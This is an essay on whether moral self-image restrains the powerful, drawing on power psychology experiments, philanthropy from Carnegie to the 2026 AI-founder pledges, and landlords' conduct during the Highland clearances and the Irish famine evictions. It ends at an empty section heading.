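Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky studied how powerful people can misbehave and still approve of themselves. In *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), they asked Dutch students to recall either having power or lacking it. Some of the students then rated how acceptable it was to overstate travel expenses, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who had recalled having power were stricter, giving an average rating of 5.8, compared with 7.2 among those who had recalled lacking it. The other students rolled dice alone in a cubicle and reported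 their scores, which determined how many lottery tickets they received. Honest reports would have averaged about 50. Students who had recalled lacking power reported an average of 59, and those who had recalled having it reported 70.

In later experiments, the powerful students condemned speeding and tax-dodging in other people but excused the same acts in themselves. Students who thought of power they had not deserved instead judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. A ruler's conscience might therefore restrain her less if she believes she deserves her power, and rulers can usually find reasons to believe that.

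One of the three researchers, Stapel, later admitted to fabricating data in dozens of other papers. Investigators did not find fraud in this one, whose data Lammers had collected, but the samples were small and the effect still needs a large independent test. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) provides some indirect support, with suggestive experimental evidence that power over others weakens principled moral reasoning, which makes people more self-interested. If that is right, a ruler could go on wanting to be good while her standards of goodness steadily fell.

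### People for whom being good matters more

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how central being caring, fair or honest is to a person's idea of who she is. Moral identity differs slightly from moral self-image, since a person can think she is good even if being good matters little to her.

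In an experiment by DeCelles and colleagues, students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, and then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whether their moral identity was weak or strong. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The researchers also surveyed working adults and found a similar pattern in how people said they treated their employers.

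This experiment is the clearest evidence that power reveals character, and the best psychological support for the hope that moral self-image restrains the powerful. People who cared about being good became less selfish when they felt powerful. But the experiment was small, with about a hundred students, and it is in tension with the finding that honesty failed to protect leaders who could pay themselves. The two results are compatible, because honesty and moral identity are different traits. Where they suggest different conclusions, the finding about leaders is better evidence, because the leaders held power and used it repeatedly, whereas the students had only remembered having it and made one choice.

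### Who is watching?

Most of these experiments don't clearly show whether powerful people want to be good or to look good. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) came closer to separating the two by sorting experiments according to whether others could see what the participants did. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping. Power increased visible help by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, and reduced invisible help by 0.37, though the reduction was only borderline significant. Power also increased helping when an appeal stressed the benefits to the helper, but not when it stressed the benefits to others.

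The figure for visible help rests on only ten results from four sources. Two of those sources, a published article and an unpublished manuscript, list experiments with identical numbers of participants, so the same people may be counted twice. Most of the 106 results could not be sorted. If the finding holds, power makes people care more about reputation but no more about private virtue, which is bad news for anyone relying on moral self-image.

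Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that power, meaning control over what others get, went with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning others' respect, went with less. A ruler who stopped caring about her subjects' respect would have power without the restraint that seems to come with status. Yet *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. People in powerful roles were readier than people in respected ones to prevent harm at some risk to their reputation, so not caring what others think can free a person to do unpopular good as well as harm. Among 150 people, those who felt more powerful also gave more in an anonymous dictator game.

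### Who ends up in power?

If power mostly reveals character, it matters a great deal who gets it. In 2010, Paul Babiak and colleagues assessed 203 managers and executives and found that about 4 per cent reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, several times the rate in the general population. This is the most quoted figure, but the managers' and executives' companies had picked them for development programmes, so they were not a random sample of leaders.

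Meta-analyses give smaller effects. Karen Landay and colleagues reported in 2019 that psychopathic traits correlated only 0.07 with becoming a leader. For narcissism, Emily Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.16 in 2015, which they attributed to narcissists' tendency to be outgoing.

Small correlations matter more at the very top. Suppose a ruler is one in a million on the mixture of qualities and luck that wins power, or about 4.75 standard deviations above average, and that the same correlations hold that far out. Her expected narcissism would be 0.16 × 4.75, or 0.76 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 78 per cent of people. Her expected psychopathy would be 0.07 × 4.75, or 0.33 standard deviations above average, higher than about 63 per cent. Those averages are worrying, but many rulers could still be decent. However, the correlations come mostly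 from offices and student groups, and coups may select for ruthlessness far more strongly than office promotions do.

How people gain power affects what kind of people end up with it. In a 2020 paper, Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported measuring students' personalities and checking more than a decade later who had gained power at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had done no better than anyone else. Intimidating colleagues helped them, but their poor relationships with people whose support they needed offset that gain. Such relationships hold an ambitious person back only while that person needs allies, so someone who could seize a country with drones would not have to be likeable.

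Pay and the opportunity to take bribes also affect who applies for government jobs. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want these jobs. In Denmark, where officials have few chances to take bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that honest students were more likely to want them.

### What laboratory power lacks

Nobody in these experiments stayed in power for long. A student leader knows that she will soon be an ordinary student again and may run into her followers. Someone who rules for life has years to get used to small abuses, surround herself with flatterers and forget what it was like to depend on anyone. Bendahan and colleagues saw leaders change over a single experiment, but nobody knows whether the change would level off or continue for decades.

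The stakes in these studies were also tiny. Taking a few extra points does nobody serious harm, so people can do it without feeling wicked, and returning an envelope takes so little effort that they needn't be especially good to do it. A leader with three followers can keep each of them in mind, but a ruler with two million subjects will know most of them as figures in a report. One of that ruler's decisions about water or land could hurt more people than have ever taken part in experiments on power.

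Finally, laboratory leaders have no rivals, but they answer to the experimenter, who sets the rules and can stop the game. Real autocrats answered to nobody and lived in fear of generals, cousins and mobs, and some of their cruelty was a response to that fear. Some writers therefore expect that a truly secure ruler would be kinder. The experiments cannot settle whether this is true, because the student leaders were never in danger of being killed by their followers.

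## How much do the very rich give away when giving is voluntary?

The millionaires who shared €100 with a poor stranger gave up almost nothing, but Andrew Carnegie gave away nearly all of the fortune he made in Pittsburgh steel. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*, estimates that he gave roughly $350 million over 18 years, about 90 per cent of what he had. His gifts paid for 2,509 libraries, among many other things. Tax deductions explain little of this giving, because the United States had none for charitable gifts until 1917, two years before he died.

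### Carnegie's libraries and Carnegie's mill

In *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889), Carnegie argued that a rich man holds his surplus money as a trustee for the public. He should give it away himself, while he is alive to see what works, rather than leave it to his heirs or to officials. A man who died rich would die "disgraced". Although that sounds like a worry about reputation, Carnegie had already applied much the same standard to himself in private. In December 1868, aged 33, he wrote himself a memorandum that called amassing wealth one of the worst kinds of idolatry. He feared that many more years of business would degrade him for good, and he resolved to retire at 35 and spend everything above $50,000 a year on good causes. He didn't keep the resolution, and stayed in business until he was 65.

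Carnegie's steelworkers saw little of his generosity. In 1892 the union's contract at his Homestead mill, outside Pittsburgh, was about to run out. Skilled men's pay there rose and fell with the price of steel, but stopped falling once steel reached $25 a ton. The company wanted to lower that floor to $22, and the union offered $24. Carnegie had gone to Scotland for the summer, leaving the dispute to his chairman, Henry Clay Frick, whom he had encouraged to run the mill without a union. Frick locked the workers out and hired 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. At least ten people died in the fighting when the guards arrived on 6 July. State troops occupied the town, the union gave up in November, and the company cut wages and put many men on twelve-hour shifts.

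Six years before Homestead, Carnegie had published articles defending unions and condemning employers who replaced strikers. Homestead seems to have hurt him. He wrote in his autobiography that nothing else in his life had wounded him so deeply. In the same book he recalled a telegram in which the workers called him "kind master" and offered to do whatever he wished. In his telling, he was on the workers' side and Frick was to blame.

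His theory of giving also made it easier to pay people less. He thought a large sum spent on public institutions did poor people more good than the same sum given to them in small amounts over many years. By that reasoning, a dollar did more good spent on a library than paid to a steelworker. Margaret Byington, who studied Homestead for a survey of the Pittsburgh region in the 1900s, heard workers say they would rather have kept their wages, and that a man who worked twelve hours a day had no use for a library.

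When Carnegie retired in 1901, he eventually did set aside $4 million for injured and elderly employees and another $1 million for the libraries in the mill towns, together about 1.4 per cent of his lifetime gifts. He had just sold the company, so he no longer had to choose between his workers' pay and his profits. His wish to deserve his wealth seems to have been sincere, and it led him to give away a huge amount of money. But he decided which good deeds counted, and fair treatment of the men at Homestead wasn't among them. He still needed steelworkers in 1892, though he didn't need those particular ones. We can't tell from his case alone whether the libraries also eased his conscience about the mill, which would be an example of moral licensing (behaving worse after a good deed because it seems to have earned permission).

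### What billionaires give now

Carnegie was unusual even among the rich men of his time. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt gave little apart from the $1 million that founded Vanderbilt University. Most of today's billionaires are closer to Vanderbilt. In 2023 *Forbes* estimated that the 400 richest Americans had given away more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, less than 6 per cent of their combined wealth. The magazine counted money that had reached working charities, but not money still in the donors' own foundations.

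A handful of people account for much of that total. Warren Buffett has given more than $60 billion since 2006. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large block of Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, had given away about $26 billion by the end of 2025, mostly without conditions. By contrast, the foundation of Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, or about 0.05 per cent of his wealth. More than three-quarters of that went to another nonprofit he had founded, which runs a school in Texas. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) also describes a $20 million transfer from the foundation to a charitable account that Musk advises.

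Musk has promised to do far more. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, which Buffett and Bill Gates had launched two years earlier to persuade billionaires to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Gates and Buffett say Carnegie's essay inspired them, but Lichtenberg observes that the Pledge asks for less than Carnegie did, since he wanted the rich to give away nearly everything before they died. The Pledge is a moral promise with no legal force, and nobody audits it.

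The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank in Washington, attempted an audit in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 166 per cent after inflation. Laura and John Arnold were the only couple still living who had given away half their wealth. Twenty-two American signatories had died, and eight of them had met the target. The Pledge's staff called the report misleading and said it relied on incomplete data.

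Rising wealth doesn't prove a donor's bad faith. Suppose a woman's fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and she gives away 5 per cent of it at the end of each year. After 15 years she has given away 98 per cent of the sum she started with, but she is still 47 per cent richer. Buffett's shares grew in value faster than he could give them away, and he eventually admitted that his original plan wasn't feasible. Still, a donor who means to give away half of a growing fortune can see that she must give faster, and most signatories have not done so. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

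Much of the money that billionaires give away doesn't reach a working charity for years. The Institute estimated that the original signatories had given $206 billion, and that about 80 per cent of it had gone to private foundations, which donors often control. American foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year or face a tax. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts at organisations such as Fidelity Charitable, have no such minimum. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants whenever she likes. Donor-advised funds held about $250 billion in 2023.

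The money also doesn't mainly go to the poor. The writer Ken Stern found that 34 of the 50 largest gifts from individuals to American public charities in 2012 went to educational institutions, mostly universities, and none went to a charity that mainly served poor people. The main exception is the Gates Foundation, which spends billions on vaccines and disease control in poor countries. Stern didn't count gifts to foundations, so his figure somewhat understates the richest donors' interest in poverty.

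### Thiel's campaign against the Pledge

The investor Peter Thiel, who never signed the Giving Pledge, told the *New York Times* in 2026 that he had privately urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw, and that most of those he had spoken to at least regretted signing. He calls the Pledge an "Epstein-adjacent" club for baby boomers, a reference to Gates's meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The newspaper counted 113 individuals or families who joined in the first five years and 43 in the most recent five.

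The fall in new signatures suggests that many billionaires signed the pledge partly because people they admired had signed. If they had signed because they privately felt they ought to give, it shouldn't matter much to them whether the pledge is fashionable. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the keenest presumably signed first, and those who don't sign may still give. Nobody knows yet whether the signatories who regret their promises will break them.

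Thiel also offers billionaires a way to keep their money and still think well of themselves. He has warned Musk that his fortune would end up with left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates, so on this view keeping it is the responsible thing to do. According to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article in *The Economist*, Musk already regards his companies as his great contribution to humanity, citing Tesla's electric cars, SpaceX's exploration of space and the political debate on X. He has also accused Scott of making the world worse with her donations. If he sincerely believes all this, his wish to be good gives him no reason to donate.

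### The AI fortunes of 2026

AI has made a new group of people very rich, and some of them have promised more than any earlier generation. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at about $79 billion in October, based on the share price in the company's last private funding round. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the offering price raised that to $112 billion. The founders would still keep an average of about $4 billion each.

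Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company, in its filing with regulators, calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half, and that the fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has already transferred the 5 per cent, but it wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company and not a charitable foundation. The fund has no duty to spend a minimum each year or publish tax returns, although Anthropic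 says it will report on what the fund does. About half the company's employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the valuation from the company's 2025 restructuring. The foundation can also appoint the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). This is the most secure of these commitments, because charity law prevents the foundation from handing its assets back to private owners. It also has the least to do with generosity, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and the charity kept this stake as the business grew, so no billionaire gave up a fortune to create it.

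Musk responded to Anthropic's fund within a day. He recommended giving shares directly to the public, and pledged one of his own SpaceX shares to every American child. In late November SpaceX said it would put one newly issued share in each active Trump Account, a government-backed savings account for children, and that Musk would match it. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that two shares for nearly 70 million accounts would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 per child. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts will qualify. Musk has since promised another share every year, without explaining how that would work.

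| Commitment | Approximate value | What could still stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Any founder may revoke his or her part |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company controls the fund and has announced no timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | Its directors decide how fast to spend, but the money must serve charitable purposes |
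| SpaceX's share for each child | $9 billion | SpaceX plans to transfer the shares in December 2026 |
| Musk's matching share | $9 billion | Musk plans to give in June 2027, when he is free to transfer his stock |

The cost to Musk would be modest. His own shares would be worth about $8.9 billion, and because he owns roughly 45 per cent of SpaceX, he would also bear about $4 billion of the company's half. The total is 1.6 per cent of the $812 billion that *Forbes* estimated he had in late November. That would still be many times what he has given before. Bloomberg put his total giving from 2021 to 2024 at about $1.4 billion.

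These donors are much more willing to give up money than control. Musk will keep about 82 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, because the new shares carry one vote each and his carry ten. At Anthropic, a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Sataua explains that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his stock and still help decide how to cast those votes. The founders are more constrained than Musk, however, because an independent trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Carnegie likewise fought to run the Homestead mill as he liked, then gave away the profits. A ruler with the same preference might fund hospitals generously but never let her subjects decide anything.

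### Why they give

The 2026 pledges came at a convenient time. Rao notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) that the company was preparing to sell shares while the public was turning against AI, and makes a similar point about technology firms in general in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child* (2026). But concern for reputation can't fully explain Anthropic's pledge. As doctoral students, two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charities did the most good, and in 2010, before he had a company to protect, Amodei wrote a blog post explaining his own donations.

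Tax breaks reduce the cost of giving but don't eliminate it. Say an American billionaire owns a $100 share bought long ago for almost nothing. If she sells it, she owes $23.80 in federal capital gains tax and keeps $76.20. If she gives it to charity, she saves up to $35 in income tax. Even with the full saving, giving the share away leaves her about $41 worse off than selling it, and worse off still than keeping it. Someone who cared only about money would not make the gift. Tax breaks do help explain why donors favor foundations and donor-advised funds, which let them take the deduction long before a charity receives anything.

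Francie Ostrower interviewed 99 wealthy New York donors for *Why the Wealthy Give* (1995). Many described giving as an obligation that came with privilege. They gave heavily to institutions they had ties to, such as the universities they had attended and the museums and hospitals where they and their friends sat on the boards. They cared mostly about the opinions of other wealthy donors, and much less about those of the general public or the people who benefited. Donors may flatter themselves in interviews, but their admission that they cared about their standing is more believable because it doesn't flatter them.

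Few donors hide their names when they can, which also suggests that they care about their reputation. Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad reported in 1996 that only four of 1,950 donors to Yale Law School in one year chose to be anonymous. They and William Harbaugh also found that when a charity publishes its donors in brackets, such as $500 to $999, most people in a bracket give the minimum that gets them into it. A donor who cared only about the cause, or only about her own conscience, would have no reason to choose exactly $500. Reputation has a smaller effect when the sums are small and the giver is in a familiar place. Adriaan Soetevent had 30 Dutch churches replace closed collection bags with open baskets, so that neighbours could see each other's gifts. Collections for outside causes rose by about 10 per cent, but the effect faded, and collections for the church itself didn't change, so churchgoers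 had already been giving most of the money when their neighbours couldn't see.

Among the very rich, Chuck Feeney comes closest to giving with no audience. He co-founded the Duty Free Shoppers chain and in 1984 secretly transferred almost his entire stake to a charitable foundation. He based it in Bermuda, where it could operate without publicity, and so lost the American tax deduction. Recipients couldn't put his name on their buildings and often didn't know who was paying. *Forbes* went on listing him among the richest Americans. His secret came out only in 1997, when the sale of the business threatened to expose it. He eventually gave away about $8 billion, kept about $2 million, and lived in a rented flat in San Francisco until he died in 2023.

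Tax benefits can't explain Feeney's giving, and for those thirteen years neither can nearly any concern for reputation. He must have acted from altruism, a wish to see himself as good, or both. His case shows that a very rich person can give up almost everything for strangers who will never thank him, but hardly anyone else has done this, which is largely why he is famous.

For everyone else, delay is a rough way to tell altruism from the wish to see oneself as generous. A donor who mainly wants to see herself that way can do so from the day she signs a pledge or fills a donor-advised fund, while an altruist isn't satisfied until the money has helped somebody. If many donors cared mainly about their self-image, we'd expect large sums to sit in foundations and funds, as they do. But a donor may also wait because she hopes to have more to give later, or because she finds it hard to spend billions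 well, as Musk says he does. Scott has given away billions a year with a small team, which makes that last explanation less convincing.

### Critics and defenders

Anand Giridharadas, in *Winners Take All* (2018), accuses rich donors of trying to do more good without reducing the harm they do. He argues that they pay for scholarships while lobbying against the taxes and labour laws that would help more people, so their giving protects the system that made them rich. Carnegie's "Gospel of Wealth" is one of his main examples. The philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation lets one person shape public life without answering to voters or customers, and that taxpayers subsidise it through the tax deduction for charitable gifts. He still sees a place for foundations because they can try risky, long-term projects that governments and companies avoid.

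Beth Breeze, a British scholar of fundraising, replies in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021) that critics pick out the worst donors and assume bad motives that the evidence doesn't support. She also worries that contempt for donors will discourage them, and Thiel's success suggests that she has a point. A measles vaccine protects a child whatever the donor's motives. And money that a billionaire doesn't donate doesn't go to the government unless it is taxed, so it may well go into a yacht or another company.

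Breeze is right that philanthropy does a great deal of good, but the critics are closer to the difficulty that dependants would face, which is that donors choose whom to help and can stop at any time. Fore reports in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard'* that Americans gave a record $617 billion to charity in 2025. Their federal government spent about $7 trillion, much of it on pensions and medical care that people could claim as a right, whether or not a donor would have chosen to help them.

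Gates, who has promised nearly all of his fortune, agrees that giving can't replace that kind of claim. In November 2026 he said the main responsibility for dealing with inequality "will always rest with governments", and that philanthropy is too voluntary to serve as a safety net. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*, reports that he wants governments to tax robots and AI use, and to tax billionaires more heavily as AI makes them richer. He is hopeful about young AI donors, but expects them to give from whatever is left after those taxes. His proposal depends on a government strong enough to collect the money, and California's proposed billionaire tax has already prompted some of the state's richest residents to move. The ruler with the robot army would be both the government and the donor, so nobody could tax her.

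## Did noblesse oblige last once tenants and slaves were no longer useful?

Noblesse oblige, French for "nobility obliges", is the belief that high rank carries a duty to look after those below. The Duke of Lévis published the phrase as a maxim in 1808, but the belief is far older. Unlike a billionaire philanthropist, who chooses whom to help, a traditional landlord was supposed to help the particular families who lived on his land. A landlord who held this belief could not treat relief in a bad year as optional. If his tenants starved while he dined well, he had failed to be the man he thought he was.

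Noblesse oblige ought to restrain people more than a general wish to be generous. To test this, we need cases in which dependents stopped being useful to people who still believed they had a duty to them. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands and Ireland faced this situation in the nineteenth century, as did American slaveholders whenever someone they owned grew too old to work.

### What landlords gave and what they got back

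In a bad year a decent landlord let the rent go unpaid and brought in grain meal to sell below cost. In ordinary years he might charge less rent than a stranger would have offered, let a widow stay in her cottage, or find a tenant's son a place in a regiment. His tenants worked for him, deferred to him and generally voted as he wished, which he could check because British voters had no secret ballot until 1872. Highland chiefs had also needed fighting men, and clansmen believed their loyalty gave them a lasting claim to live on clan land. The government broke the chiefs' private armies in the 1740s, but long afterwards landlords were still promising farms to families who supplied a recruit for the British army.

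The historian E. P. Thompson thought the poor did much to enforce the gentry's side of this bargain. His 1971 essay on the "moral economy" of the English crowd describes how, when bread became too expensive in the eighteenth century, crowds stopped grain wagons, sold the grain at what they considered a fair price, and often gave the money to the owner. They believed custom and old statutes entitled them to do this, and many magistrates partly agreed. Magistrates who feared a riot pressed farmers to sell locally and cheaply. In later essays Thompson described the gentry's generosity as partly theatre, in which a few well-timed gifts earned much deference. If he was right, noblesse oblige should weaken once the gentry no longer fear the poor.

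Alexis de Tocqueville expected noblesse oblige to disappear for a different reason. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he wrote that law or custom had bound the old landed aristocracy to help its servants in distress. Factory owners, the new aristocracy, asked their workers only for labour and gave them only wages, so neither side felt bound to the other. The owners wore men out and then left them to public charity, and he thought them one of the harshest aristocracies that had ever existed. However, his contrast makes the landowners look better than they were, because the lords he had in mind still needed their people.

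### Kelp and the Passenger Vessels Act

During the wars with France, kelp-making was the main industry of the Hebrides, the islands off Scotland's west coast. Workers cut seaweed at low tide, dried it and burned it to get an alkali for making soap and glass. The wars had cut off a cheaper Spanish alternative. Kelp-making employed roughly 25,000 to 40,000 crofters, tenants with plots too small to support a family. Most of the profits went to the landlords, who were alarmed when their tenants began leaving for North America.

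The Highland Society, whose members included many landowners, sent the government three reports on why people were emigrating from the Highlands and how to improve the region. In them, the Society used the hardships of the voyage to argue for regulating emigrant ships. Parliament responded with the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited how many passengers a ship could carry and specified the food it had to provide, and fares rose steeply.

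Lord Selkirk, who was settling Highlanders in Canada, attacked the Act two years later in a book, a chapter of which appears in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*. The Society had called seven pounds of meat a week "absolutely necessary" for each passenger. Selkirk pointed out that this included babies, and that according to one survey a Highland farming family ate less than five pounds of meat in a year. The Act gave emigrants more room than the government gave soldiers on troopships. The Society had also told Parliament that 53 people had died on one voyage, but it had heard this secondhand, and it never named the ship or tried to find out who was responsible. The Society's published history described the rules as a necessary burden on emigrant voyages. Selkirk had heard many people rejoice that the fares would leave tenants at their superiors' mercy.

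Selkirk had his own reasons to want cheap passages, but he based most of his case on the Society's own writings. He allowed that its members might have meant well, and some probably did. Conditions on several emigrant ships had been terrible, so a landlord could support the Act, keep his kelp workers and feel humane. In handling the 53 deaths, the Society acted much like the students who didn't press the button in the dictator game, because it had a story that suited it and didn't look further.

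The price of kelp fell after the war ended in 1815, when Spanish supplies returned and chemists found a cheaper way to make alkali from salt. A ton fetched £9 in Liverpool in 1823 and £3 13s 4d in 1828. By then the Western Isles had about 80 per cent more people than in 1755, partly because landlords had divided the land into small crofts to house more kelp workers. Many landlords decided that emigration was the best thing for their tenants. They cancelled arrears, paid for passages and evicted people who wouldn't go.

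One of the Society's most alarming reports about emigration had apparently come from Benbecula, a leading kelp island. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, who owned Benbecula, South Uist and Barra, shipped more than 1,500 islanders to Canada. Witnesses described constables hunting down those who hid.

Gordon had not lobbied for the 1803 Act. He had bought the islands after the old families ran into debt, and by the end of the 1850s more than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands in this way. Tenants were therefore treated differently partly because they had new landlords, which makes it harder to say that any one man stopped listening to his conscience. But it also exposes a weakness in noblesse oblige, since the duty belonged to a family with a long history on the land, and tenants could not make a buyer take it on.

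### How Sutherland's managers explained the clearances

The Countess of Sutherland owned most of the county of Sutherland, and her husband, Lord Stafford, was one of the richest men in Britain. She kept her land and hardly needed money, yet between about 1807 and 1821 the couple's managers moved thousands of people from the inland valleys to the coast and rented the valleys to sheep farmers.

James Loch, who ran the family's estates, defended this in a book published in 1820. He argued that the inland people had lived close to famine on land that could not support them, and that chiefs had kept so many there because they wanted soldiers, whom they no longer needed. Sheep would use the hills better, while the tenants could prosper by fishing from the new harbours the estate was building. He promised that they would also become more industrious. To make sure of it, the managers gave them plots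 too small to live on, so that they would have to fish or work for wages.

Some of this was true. Famine had been a recurrent danger in the valleys. The family also spent so much on roads, bridges and harbours that Loch later claimed it had taken no rent out of the county between 1811 and 1833 and had put in another £60,000. Even if he exaggerated, greed is a poor explanation for what the Staffords did, and they seem to have thought of themselves as improvers.

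The managers' own interests were less noble. Patrick Sellar, who carried out some of the most notorious removals, rented one of the new sheep farms himself. In 1816 a court acquitted him of killing people by evicting them. An improving landlord had evicted Sellar's grandfather, a poor tenant. The family had since risen to a university education and a legal career, and Sellar took this as proof that eviction did people good.

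The owners in Sutherland still wanted to see themselves as good, but this stopped protecting the tenants because the owners had changed their idea of what a good landlord did. They had once felt obliged to keep people on the land, but now they could burn a family's house for the sake of a better life that the family had not asked for and might never get. Fishing disappointed many of the people who moved. In the 1840s the managers were still arguing among themselves about how hungry the valleys had been before the clearances, and one complained in an 1845 letter to Loch about "morbid Philanthropists" who imagined that the old days had been comfortable.

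### Highland landlords who paid for relief

Blight destroyed the Highland potato crop in 1846, and by the end of the year about three-quarters of the people in the north-west and the Hebrides had nothing to eat. Kelp had been worthless for decades, and many crofters could not pay rent. If landlords had looked after their tenants only because the tenants were useful, they would have done nothing to help.

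T. M. Devine, the leading historian of this famine, found that many landlords spent heavily on relief and that officials censured only a minority. Norman MacLeod of MacLeod, who owned much of Skye, ruined himself by feeding people and had to take a clerk's job in London. Walter Frederick Campbell, who owned most of Islay, was already deep in debt and went bankrupt. The Duke of Sutherland, the Countess's son, paid for relief on his own estate.

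The law doesn't explain this very well, because able-bodied people in Scotland had no legal right to relief. Outside pressure explains some of it. Officials wrote stern letters to landlords who did too little, and threatened to recover the cost from those who could afford to help. The disaster in Ireland a year earlier had also shown what neglect would look like. But few landlords would bankrupt themselves to avoid an official reprimand. MacLeod is as good an example as any in the Highlands of a powerful man who ruined himself financially to help people who were no longer useful to him. We can't tell whether he did it mainly because he cared about them or because he couldn't bear to be a chief who let his people starve, and in his case the motive made no difference to them.

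Most landlords kept up the effort for a few years. In 1849 rumours spread that the government would make each parish support its able-bodied poor at the landlords' expense. The charity that had been feeding much of the region announced it would stop in 1850. Between 1846 and 1856 landlords paid for almost 11,000 people to emigrate, with the number peaking in 1851.

Sir James Matheson helped his tenants through a famine and then removed many of them. He had made a fortune trading in China, much of it from opium, and bought the island of Lewis in 1844. He spent lavishly on food and public works there, and the Queen made him a baronet for relieving the famine. From 1851 his estate shipped more than 2,000 islanders to Canada, choosing mainly those who were furthest behind with their rent. He paid their fares and wrote off their debts, so he could regard this as a further kindness, and some emigrants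 were glad to go. Those who wanted to stay had little choice once his manager put them on the list.

### What it cost an Irish landlord to keep his tenants

Since June 1847, Irish landlords had been facing the cost that Highland landlords dreaded. Parliament had made Irish property owners pay for most famine relief, and each district had to raise the money through a land tax called the poor rate. The landlord owed the whole tax on any holding valued at £4 or less. On a holding worth more, the tenant paid the tax and could take about half off his rent.

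Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants on holdings valued at £3 each, and the rate is five shillings in the pound, or 25 per cent. He owes £75 a year even if none of them pays him any rent. If he evicts them all and lets the land as a single farm valued at £300 to a tenant who can pay, the new tenant pays the £75 and deducts half of it from the rent, so the tax costs the landlord £37.50.

An amendment to the same law, by the politician William Gregory, gave landlords a way to remove tenants. It denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so a starving family had to give up its land to be fed. The Irish Times' *Tenants evicted to avoid poor rates* describes vast numbers of smallholders in Tipperary surrendering their farms in the autumn of 1847. Landlords often insisted on getting the house too, then paid gangs to pull it down so that the family could not come back.

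Ó Murchadha's fairly cautious estimate in *Famine Clearances* is that landlords permanently evicted about half a million people, not counting informal evictions and supposedly voluntary surrenders. Scoilnet's *The Great Irish Famine*, a history for schools, puts the number at 100,000 farm families, which matches his estimate if families averaged about five members. Ciarán Reilly, a historian at Maynooth University, estimates 250,000 families, but that looks too high. Police began counting evictions only in 1849 and recorded nearly 250,000 people, not families, as permanently evicted over the next six years. In County Clare, landlords evicted about one person in ten between 1849 and 1854.

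Tax explains much of the timing of the clearances, which began suddenly at the end of 1847, soon after the new law, and had mostly ended by 1854. Many landlords were close to insolvency after years without rent, and believed that they would lose their estates if they kept their tenants. But Ó Murchadha also describes owners of large estates who were in no financial trouble and used the famine as an opportunity to finish reorganising their land. Some landlords evicted so many people that nobody was left to farm the land, and it lay waste for years. They did this partly because they feared that Parliament would soon give tenants new rights that would prevent evictions.

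Before the famine, fear kept some landlords from evicting, because secret societies of tenants attacked those who did. By late 1847 hunger, disease and prison had broken most of these groups. Tenants shot seven landlords that autumn and winter, including Denis Mahon of Roscommon, who had removed thousands of people, but such revenge had become rare. Landlords did most of their evicting when the poor were too weak to resist, as one would expect from Thompson's account of the English crowd. Reilly thinks they would have evicted far more people if legislation had not given tenants some security.

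### What the evicting landlords told themselves

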